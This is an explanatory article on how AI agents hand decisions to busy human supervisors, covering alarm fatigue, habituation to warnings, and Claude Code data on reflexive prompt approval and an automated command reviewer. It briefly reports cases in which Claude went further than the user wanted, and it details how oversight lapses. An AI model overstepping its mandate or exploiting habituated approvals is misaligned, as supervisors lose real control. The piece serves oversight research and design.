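# Agent handoffs that keep part-time human supervisors making real decisions

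## What a handoff is and what counts as a real decision

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents can now work for hours at a stretch, and the person responsible usually does something else in the meantime. That person still has to decide some things, such as whether the agent may delete a file, what an ambiguous instruction meant, and whether the finished work is good enough. A handoff is any point at which the agent passes a decision or a report on its work to a person. Handoffs guard against mistakes only if the person judges what the agent hands over. Someone who has approved dozens of similar requests in a day may have stopped doing so, and the approval log may not show it.

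### How an agent stops and asks

Anthropic's explainer *Trustworthy agents* describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. In the explainer's example, Anthropic's model Claude transcribes the receipts from a business trip and submits them as an expense claim. The employer's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, but Claude does not know what the cap is. It might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. An escalation is an agent's choice to pass a decision to a person instead of settling it itself.

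Other stops come from the harness, the software that runs around the model and carries out the actions it proposes, and do not depend on the model's judgement. The harness checks each proposed command against rules that forbid some actions and allow others. If no rule covers the command, the harness holds it until the person approves or rejects it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the software enforces these rules, not the model. Anthropic notes that written instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

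The person typically sees the name of a tool, its exact input, such as the text of a command, and a choice between yes and no. The simplest version in Anthropic's developer documentation prints the request in a terminal and treats any answer other than "y" as a refusal. Fuller versions let the person edit the command, refuse it with a reason that the model reads, or approve it and let matching commands skip the prompt in future. The pause has no time limit. An application can notify the person by Slack, email or phone and wait, or it can save the session, shut down and resume when the answer comes.

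How often Claude Code stops for a person's approval depends on a setting. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Interactive sessions now start by default in a different mode, in which a separate model approves or blocks most of those actions in the person's place.

### Five kinds of handoff

Suppose a team lead at a software company asks an agent one evening to clear out the inactive customer records overnight. The agent can read and change the live customer database and can message the lead. The instruction does not define "inactive". About 12,000 customers have bought nothing for two years, but 300 of them still pay for a support contract, which the company stores in a different part of the database. The lead is also running two other agents, has calls until late and meetings from nine the next morning, and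 reads the agent's messages on a phone between calls and meetings.

The job is invented but realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning. The same post rates deleting rows from a live database as a seven on a ten-point scale of harm. Some developers keep unattended agents away from such actions altogether. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts a session once the user has been away for 30 minutes. Its policy permits inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible local maintenance, but rules out payments, external publication and destructive changes to the system. A deletion job cannot stay entirely within limits like these, so somebody has to approve the step that is hard to undo.

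Five kinds of handoff can arise on the way there.

| Handoff | In the customer-records job | What the supervisor can supply | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | "Run this command?", followed by a command that deletes 12,000 rows | Yes, no, or an edited command | The command waits |
| Plan approval | "List the inactive customers, back up their records, delete them, report" | Approval, changes or a refusal | The work does not start |
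| Clarifying question | "Does inactive mean no purchases or no logins?" | The missing fact or preference | The agent waits, or guesses if its set-up lets it |
| Progress summary | "6,000 records checked, none deleted so far" | A change of direction, if one seems necessary | The work goes on |
| Completion report | "12,000 inactive records deleted" | Acceptance or a correction | The result stands |

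Permission prompts and plan approvals are both approval requests, in which the person allows or refuses something the agent proposes. A permission prompt covers one action. The harness usually generates it, which is why its text is often a raw command. A plan approval covers the whole course of the work. In Claude Code the person can approve the plan and let the work run, approve it but check each edit, or send it back with comments, and can also rewrite the plan in a text editor first. Anthropic introduced the feature because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts when a task involves dozens of actions, and because it finds that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. The drawback is that the person has to decide before the work begins. On the evening in question, "delete customers with no purchases in two years" looks like a reasonable plan, but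 the agent may not come across the support contracts until three hours in.

When responding to a clarifying question, the user supplies an answer rather than permission, a distinction made in the documentation of Qoder, another agent product. Claude Code presents these questions as multiple choice, up to four at a time with two to four options each, and an application can add a free-text box. Users are less likely to respond out of habit to these questions than to yes-or-no prompts, although always picking the top option is close to approving by habit.

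Progress summaries and completion reports are accounts of work, and for a supervisor who is rarely there, the last column of the table matters most. An unanswered permission prompt delays the work, but an unanswered completion report lets the agent's mistakes stand. If the agent has deleted the records of the 300 paying customers along with the rest, a lead who glances at "12,000 inactive records deleted" and goes to the next meeting has accepted the loss without deciding anything.

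### The part-time supervisor

A part-time supervisor is responsible for an agent's work but attends to it only now and then, between other tasks. The closest description comes from *ParallelPilot*, for which Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. They had started running several at once to fill the time spent waiting for a single agent to finish.

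After concentrating on one session, one participant could not remember, or even find, the instructions for another. Participants most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed an immediate response, and some came back to find that an agent had been waiting on a question for an unknown time. Several kept written summaries to remind themselves what was happening in each session, and one described reading those files instead of the code. People can hardly read everything the agents produce. Long and colleagues cite a measurement of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.

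A supervisor can know that an agent is waiting without knowing enough to answer it, so better notice of what is going on helps only up to a point. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that flags sessions in need of attention and tested it with 16 developers. The developers completed coding tickets 63% faster with it, but their sense of control and of having redirected the agents successfully did not improve significantly.

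These were practised users, and most people do not yet run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage of Codex, OpenAI's agent, in the week before June 11, 2026. Roughly two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two tasks running at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, only about one in ten kept to a single task, and more than a quarter ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. But even one agent gets only part-time supervision from someone with a full calendar. When a request reaches the lead at 9:55 in the morning, they last thought about the job the evening before and have a meeting in five minutes.

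### What makes an answer a real decision

A supervisor makes a real decision when their answer depends on the content of the request, so that they would probably have refused an unsound one. A request is unsound if someone who understood the job and had checked the facts would refuse it.

Whether an approval is a real decision depends on what the person would have done with a different request. Suppose the lead approves a deletion command that correctly leaves out the 300 paying customers. The approval was a real decision if the lead would have noticed and refused a command that included them, but not if the lead would have approved either one, even though the answer was right. The time spent is a poor guide, because ten seconds can be enough when the message explains plainly which customers the command leaves out, and five minutes can be too little when the lead is looking at a database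 command that only an engineer could read.

Data protection law draws a similar line. Under *Data protection and privacy*, a part of recent UK legislation, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples, software scores job candidates red, amber or green, and a recruiting manager looks first at the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human made every click. The same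 person can therefore make both real and empty decisions in one sitting, so it makes more sense to apply the test to each answer than to each supervisor.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reaches much the same view by looking at why an operator accepts an output. If the operator accepts it mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. Both regulators have in mind decisions about individuals, such as hiring or benefits, rather than commands in a terminal, but their reasoning applies to both. It also means that a real decision takes authority as well as attention, since a lead who reads every word but has no power to stop the job is not deciding anything either.

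### Why the approval rate is not enough

Regulators have worried about routine agreement for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarised existing guidance that human reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. But a careful reviewer will also agree with a good system most of the time.

Suppose two team leads each receive 1,000 permission prompts from their agents over several months, 20 of which are unsound. One lead reads the prompts. The other approves them by habit and occasionally refuses one because it arrives at a bad moment.

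| | Careful lead: approved | Careful lead: refused | Habitual lead: approved | Habitual lead: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 sound requests | 968 | 12 | 951 | 29 |
| 20 unsound requests | 2 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| All 1,000 requests | 970 | 30 | 970 | 30 |

Both leads approve 97% of what they see, the same share that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone is therefore not enough to tell the two leads apart.

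The base rate is the share of all requests that are in fact unsound, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The catch rate is the share of unsound requests that the supervisor refuses or corrects: 90% for the careful lead and 5% for the habitual one. A false alarm is an alert or request over something that needed no human decision. If all 980 sound commands were routine, then 980 of the 1,000 prompts were false alarms, and equally so for both leads, since the term describes the prompt and not the response to it. (A sound request is not always a false alarm. Deleting 11,700 customer records may be quite right and still deserve somebody's agreement.)

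A little algebra shows why the approval rate hides so much. Write b for the base rate, C for the catch rate and w for the share of sound requests that the supervisor wrongly refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − bC − (1 − b)w

If 2% of requests are unsound, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points. Refusing an extra 2% of sound requests lowers it by about as much. The approval rate proves that a supervisor is missing unsound requests only when those requests outnumber refusals. For example, if 10% of requests were unsound and the supervisor refused 3% of all requests, the catch rate could not exceed 30%. But drawing that conclusion requires knowing the base rate of unsound requests, which nobody knows in ordinary work because an unsound request that was approved looks like any other approval in the log.

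The catch rate can also mislead, because a lead who refuses everything scores 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people check AI work, warns that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements alongside the errors and counting wrong corrections as well. The most demanding standard of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires people to intervene on faulty outputs and trust sound ones.

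Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the problem with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Terms clash here. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to people who accept or reject an AI's recommendations, uses "false alarm" for the rejection of a correct answer, an error by the supervisor and not by the alert. "Wrong refusal" is a safer name for it. The measure of telling apart is sensitivity, written d′:

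d′ = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(wrong-refusal rate)

Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The careful lead scores 1.28 − (−2.25), or about 3.5, and the habitual lead scores −1.64 − (−1.89), or about 0.2. A score of zero would mean that the answers were unrelated to whether the requests were sound. Readiness to refuse is a separate quantity, called the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI miss shifts in the criterion.

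Twenty unsound requests give only a rough estimate of d′, though. If the habitual lead had refused one more of them and one fewer sound request, the approval rate would still be 97%, but d′ would be about 0.6. Real work seldom yields even twenty requests that someone has confirmed are unsound, which is one reason to insert some on purpose.

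## Why people stop reading alarms and warnings

The lead who approves by habit may have started out careful. Researchers have measured the same change in nurses, doctors and web users, and usually call it alarm fatigue. The term covers at least four mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Four mechanisms

| Mechanism | What happens to the person | What drives it | What should help |
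|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Expects the next alarm to be false | A history of mostly false alarms | Fewer false alarms |
| Habituation | Takes in less of a stimulus each time it returns | Repetition of the same look or sound | Fewer repeats, a rest, a new appearance |
| Vigilance decline | Misses more signals as a watch goes on | Unbroken time on watch | Shorter sessions and breaks |
| Automation bias | Adopts a machine's suggestion without checking it | A machine that is usually right | Evidence that the person can check without relying on the suggestion |

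Learned distrust is a belief about the alarm, often a reasonable one, but people can habituate to a warning without distrusting it. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) attribute habituation to an unconscious comparison in the brain. The first exposure leaves a mental model of the warning, and when a later warning resembles that model, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the screen. People can therefore habituate even to a warning that has been right every time.

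Psychologists have studied vigilance decline since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. The same decline could affect someone who watches an agent's output scroll past, or who works through fifty held requests in one sitting. It matters less for a lead who opens two requests between meetings and whose trouble is more likely to be missing context. (Observers also miss rare signals more often than common ones, however fresh they are.)

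Automation bias can lead people to miss problems as well as to take wrong actions. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events the aid failed to announce and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Participants without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

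Distrust of warnings and deference to the machine can partly cancel out in a hospital, but both lead people to approve an agent's requests. When prescribing software warns a doctor about a drug interaction, distrust pushes the doctor to override the alert, while deference pushes the doctor to comply. A permission prompt comes with an action the agent has already proposed, so a lead who thinks the prompts are pointless will approve it, and so will a lead who thinks the agent knows best.

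### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's actions are dangerous, and a detector screens them all and holds the suspicious ones for the supervisor. It flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 10% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 actions, the results are as follows:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
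| All actions | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 1,040 alerts, or 4.3%, concern a dangerous action. In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of dangerous actions that the detector flags and f the share of safe actions that it flags, then

share of alerts that are right = bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f)

Catching more of the dangerous actions hardly helps. Even if the detector flagged all 50, only 4.8% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing the share of safe actions it flags from 10% to 1% would help much more, raising the share of correct alerts to 31%. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one safe action in 220.

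A harness that asked the supervisor before every action would be right to ask 0.5% of the time. The original detector's alarms are right almost nine times as often, but the supervisor still gets 22 false alarms for every real one.

Whether an alert is worth checking depends on the stakes. If a check takes 30 seconds and would reveal the danger, it saves time on average whenever a dangerous action would take more than about 12 minutes to put right. Losing the records of 300 paying customers would take far longer than that to fix, so by this measure the lead should check every alert. People often respond differently. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) mentions a pattern called probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as responding proves useful. A lead who did this would check about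 4.3% of the alerts. If the lead chose them at random, those checks would catch about two of the 45 dangerous actions.

Checking all 1,040 alerts at 30 seconds each would take more than eight and a half hours, though, which a part-time supervisor does not have. Better discipline therefore cannot solve the problem. Most of the false alarms have to be eliminated before they reach the supervisor.

### Alarms in hospitals

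An intensive-care patient sets off an average of 950 to 987 alarm events a day, or about 40 an hour, according to research cited in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*. That research found that 15.3% of the alarms were false and 70.8% were valid, but the share of false alarms depends on what researchers count. Another study cited there found that only 16.9% of monitor alarms correctly signalled a change in the patient or a fault in a machine, and *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites a figure of 72% false for critical units. Even a valid alarm may need no response, because a patient's oxygen level can dip and recover within seconds. Clinicians call such an alarm non-actionable. The share of alarms that need no action is the most useful figure for comparison with agents, because an accurate prompt about a harmless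 command also takes up attention.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. These unnecessary alarms seemed to slow nurses' responses. The more of them a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next alarm.

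This was an observational study, and nurses may have had good reason to discount a particular patient's alarms. In a survey of 56 neonatal intensive-care nurses, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* found that only 23% went straight to the room on a critical alarm. Others looked at a handheld device first and considered other information, such as the infant's background, so a slower response can be better informed. A team lead who has not thought about a job since the previous evening has much less information for judging a warning.

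Ancker and colleagues studied on-screen alerts, which are closer to what an agent's supervisor sees. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, whose software showed reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

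Ancker and colleagues also tried to determine whether clinicians ignored reminders because they were overloaded or because reminders lost their effect with repeated exposure. If exposure were the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder often at first and then less and less. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern, a flu-vaccination reminder for older patients, and those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers concluded that overload and uninformative alerts explained the results better. However, six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians had already seen thousands of similar ones, so they may have been in the habit of dismissing reminders before the new ones appeared. The paper also cites an earlier trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

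Clinicians who overrode a reminder went on to override 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, and for drug warnings the figure was 99.9%. Many of these overrides were probably right, since a doctor who has judged a drug combination safe for a patient has little reason to reconsider. Relying on an earlier decision is riskier with an agent's requests, because a deletion command can look the same as one the lead approved an hour ago even though the agent has since found the support contracts.

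People may also dismiss a correct warning if it arrives while they are focused on another task. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and dismissing an alert unrelated to it.

### Does cutting alerts help?

The evidence suggests that removing false alarms brings back people's attention, although the effects are often modest. In one before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before their unit adopted a manual on managing them and to 46.9% afterwards. A response counted as effective if the nurse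 checked the alarm and either dealt with its cause or told a doctor, which is quite close to a real decision.

Another approach is to grade alerts by severity. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same drug interaction rules, but only one sorted its alerts into tiers. Prescribers accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%. The software at the hospital with tiers did not let prescribers override the most severe alerts, so the 100% is little evidence that they read them.

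All of these figures measure what staff did, not how patients fared. One randomised trial that did record harm to patients (Strom and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert that made it very hard to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Prescribers who saw the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed. An alert that nearly blocks an order stops more bad orders but also more good ones, and in a hospital, stopping a good order can injure someone.

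It is also easy to add alerts faster than anyone can remove them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed research on devices that track patients around the clock. Of 48 studies that looked at alerting, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Some staff had switched the alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that tiers and similar fixes have proved feasible in single-site studies. Those results don't show that the fixes work everywhere.

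### Habituation to security warnings

Distrust and habituation are hard to separate in hospital studies, because the alarms that repeat most are usually also the least useful. Computer security researchers have more control over what people see.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people as they viewed security warnings and found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply on the second exposure. In an experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about 2 seconds after three exposures. People don't need 15 seconds to reread a familiar message, so reading it faster does no harm until the message changes.

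Vance and colleagues followed 15 people through five daily sessions in a brain scanner. Every day the participants saw each of 40 warnings four times and rated how severe it was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed between showings through a red background, a symbol or a movement. Attention declined within each session and over the week, though more slowly for the polymorphic warnings. It recovered only partly overnight.

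The same paper describes a field study that tested whether behaviour showed the same pattern. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on them. Students who saw warnings with a fixed appearance refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Those who saw warnings that changed in appearance also started at 87% but ended at 76%.

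More than a third of the warnings in this study (2,695 of 7,248) listed a risky permission, so the students had no reason to regard them as mostly false. The listed permissions varied from app to app, but the fixed layout was apparently enough to make people stop paying attention. This is a concern for permission prompts that display a different command in the same box every time. Part of the decline may have another explanation, however. The students needed three apps a day, and nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky one, so some may have concluded that the rule did not matter.

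Habituation can also spread from one message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 online participants, who sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. One group saw a security warning after the first picture. The other group saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 routine notices about their score. When the warning resembled the notices, the second group was more likely to click through it. For a request to share their location, the estimated rate was about 46% in the second group, compared with 25% in the first. The study found no such difference for warnings that looked unlike the notices, but few people in either group clicked through those, so it could have missed a small effect.

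To check for tiredness, the experiment showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of the warning. They reacted no differently after 14 notices than after none, which points to habituation rather than declining vigilance. This is worrying for an agent's supervisor because the score notices had nothing to do with security. A lead who clicks away dozens of harmless prompts may be learning to click away the first dangerous one too, if it looks similar.

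### Warnings that people heed

Results like these have given users a reputation for ignoring all warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested that reputation outside the laboratory by measuring how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. The data came from people who had agreed to share their browser statistics.

| Warning | Firefox: clicked through | Chrome: clicked through |
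|---|---|---|
| Site that spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site (a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Possible interception of the connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. In earlier laboratory studies, people heeded warnings much less often, partly because the studies tested older designs and partly because participants felt safe in a laboratory. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through.

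The exception, Chrome's SSL warning, fits the account of learned distrust. Browsers base their malware and phishing warnings on a list with very few errors, but they show SSL warnings whenever a site fails to prove its identity, which is often the fault of a careless website owner rather than an attacker. Repetition alone seems too weak to explain the difference. Over roughly a month, browsers that showed any malware warnings averaged about three, and those that showed any SSL warnings averaged about four. However, some users saw many more, and Chrome repeated the SSL warning on every visit to the same site, while Firefox could remember an exception.

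Among SSL warnings, Chrome users did click through a more common error more often and faster. They clicked through the most common error 82% of the time and an expired certificate, a rarer error, 57% of the time. About half of the clicks on the most common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

Chrome named the specific error in the main text of its SSL warning, and people responded differently to different errors. Firefox named it only in a second window, after the user had started to make an exception, and there the type of error made little difference. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" for more detail on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Extra clicks did not deter people much. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may decide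 once and then click as often as necessary.

Paying attention to a warning is not much use without understanding it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to permissions during an installation, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android showed the list after the user had pressed "Download", and users could only accept everything or abandon the app. A minority still made real decisions despite this bad design. A fifth of the people in the laboratory could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

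### Forcing people to look at the key text

Changing a warning's appearance invites attention. A stricter approach withholds the "yes" button until the person has interacted with the important words. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several versions of this approach on people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game appeared to need a plug-in, and a window asked whether to install it. Some participants saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft" and others as "Miicr0s0ft".

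With the ordinary window, participants installed the suspicious plug-in almost as often as the genuine one (61% versus 63%), despite its false name. When they had to retype the publisher's name first, 60% still installed the genuine plug-in, but only 32% installed the suspicious one. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured as sensitivity (d′), rose from about 0.1 to 0.7, so they had not simply become more reluctant to install plug-ins.

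Nearly a third of the people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft" went on to install its software. Most of them could recognize the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed something odd often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A team lead could make the same mistake with an agent by reading every word of a deletion command and approving it on the assumption that somebody has a backup. The request has to show whether a backup exists, because the lead can't learn that by reading the command more slowly.

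A plain delay was less effective. In a second experiment, a game asked for access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. With the ordinary window, 57% of people allowed the harmless request and 51% allowed the dangerous one. An animated highlight with a ten-second wait cut these figures to 24% and 19%. But d′, which measures how well people distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones, stayed just under 0.2. People had become more likely to refuse both kinds of request, which counting only the dangerous ones would have missed. The groups that had to wait were small, at 34 and 37 people, so the estimate is rough.

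The third experiment deliberately produced habituation. Participants answered the same window as often as they could for several minutes, and "yes" was the only answer available. A line in the window showed how many they had answered, which was of no use to them. Then the line changed and told them to choose "no". This is how many obeyed the first time:

| Treatment of the line | Chose "no" at once |
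|---|---|
| Ordinary window | 14% |
| High-contrast colours | 15% |
| Animated highlight and a delay | 59% |
| Swiping the mouse across the text | 58% |
| Retyping the text | 73% |

High-contrast colours worked well in the plug-in experiment, where each person saw the window once, but they gave no benefit after repetition. Warnings that work on first sight therefore need testing again after people have got used to them, and so must any new design of permission prompt. In the ordinary window, 61% of people never noticed the instruction. According to a summary by Vance and colleagues, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) found that showing the window more often cut the share of people who noticed a change immediately to a third.

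Retyping worked best but took the longest. Designers of decision aids call obstacles like this cognitive forcing functions, and the effort they require adds up with every request. A lead who had to retype the key line of all 1,040 alerts in the earlier example would soon look for a way to switch them off.

### What changes when an agent asks

None of these studies involved an agent. Only the base-rate arithmetic carries over unchanged, because it applies to any detector and any rare danger. Learned distrust probably carries over too, and may grow faster with agents. A nurse who ignores an alarm may soon see the patient get worse, but a lead who approves a bad deletion may not find out until a customer complains weeks later. Until then, the lead may see the prompt as one more that was unnecessary.

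Habituation is less certain. Agents' requests vary more than a list of app permissions, and a capable agent can describe each one in fresh words, which might keep people reading for longer. But the app-store study suggests that changing the contents is not enough if the format stays the same, and explanations written by one model can also become formulaic. Random changes in appearance, like those that Vance and colleagues tested, draw equal attention to safe and dangerous requests. But a distinct appearance reserved for dangerous actions would help the lead recognize them, provided that it stayed rare and was usually right.

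An agent's greatest advantage is that it can explain why a particular case needs a person. A browser can warn that a certificate has expired, but it has no information about what the user was trying to do. An agent can report that 300 of the customers it is about to delete still pay for support. The Chrome results suggest putting such a fact in the main message, because almost nobody will open a link to find it. The lead must also be able to check the fact, since a fluent reason to approve, written by the agent requesting approval, could easily strengthen automation bias.

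A team has to remove false alarms before it makes alerts impossible to ignore. If it redesigned all 1,040 alerts first, the lead would give full attention to 995 false alarms and would learn to distrust the new design as well. Once the false alarms are gone, the few requests that remain can take more of the lead's time.

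## What users do with agents' permission prompts

Most of the direct evidence on how people answer an agent's prompts comes from Claude Code. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either approval rate, so the difference may reflect a change in who uses the product rather than less careful review.

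Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

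The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that appeared. It excludes commands that a rule allowed automatically and sessions in which the user had turned prompts off.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, the model that reviews commands in place of the person in Claude Code's default mode, on the same commands.

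The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
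| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers hardly made up for the reviewer's mistakes. They refused 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer stopped alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Five out of six testers were already approving the command at the start, so the later decline, which looks like habituation, accounts for only a small part of the failure. The students in the app-store experiment started out far more careful, but they knew exactly which permissions to refuse. Part of the testers' decline may also come from people who click quickly reaching 50 prompts sooner than people who read. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, or how many testers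 saw it late.

The setting probably lowered the catch rate. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% of 107 software practitioners were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. It is also unclear how many of the testers could read the commands. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its post but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart.

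Changing only the text of the prompt may have had the opposite effect. The dangerous command did not follow from what the agent had been doing, so an attentive reader had a good chance of noticing it. Real mistakes are often harder to see, because a command that deletes 12,000 customers instead of 11,700 looks like the natural next step in the job. An out-of-place command may also be easier to catch for the automated reviewer, which checks whether the user asked for the action. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, compared with 11% in the tester study, though the sample is too small for a precise comparison.

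Each person in the study saw one dangerous prompt, so the study gives a catch rate for the group but not for any individual. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3%, roughly the rate among Claude Code's users, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the habitual team lead and 3.5 for the careful lead.

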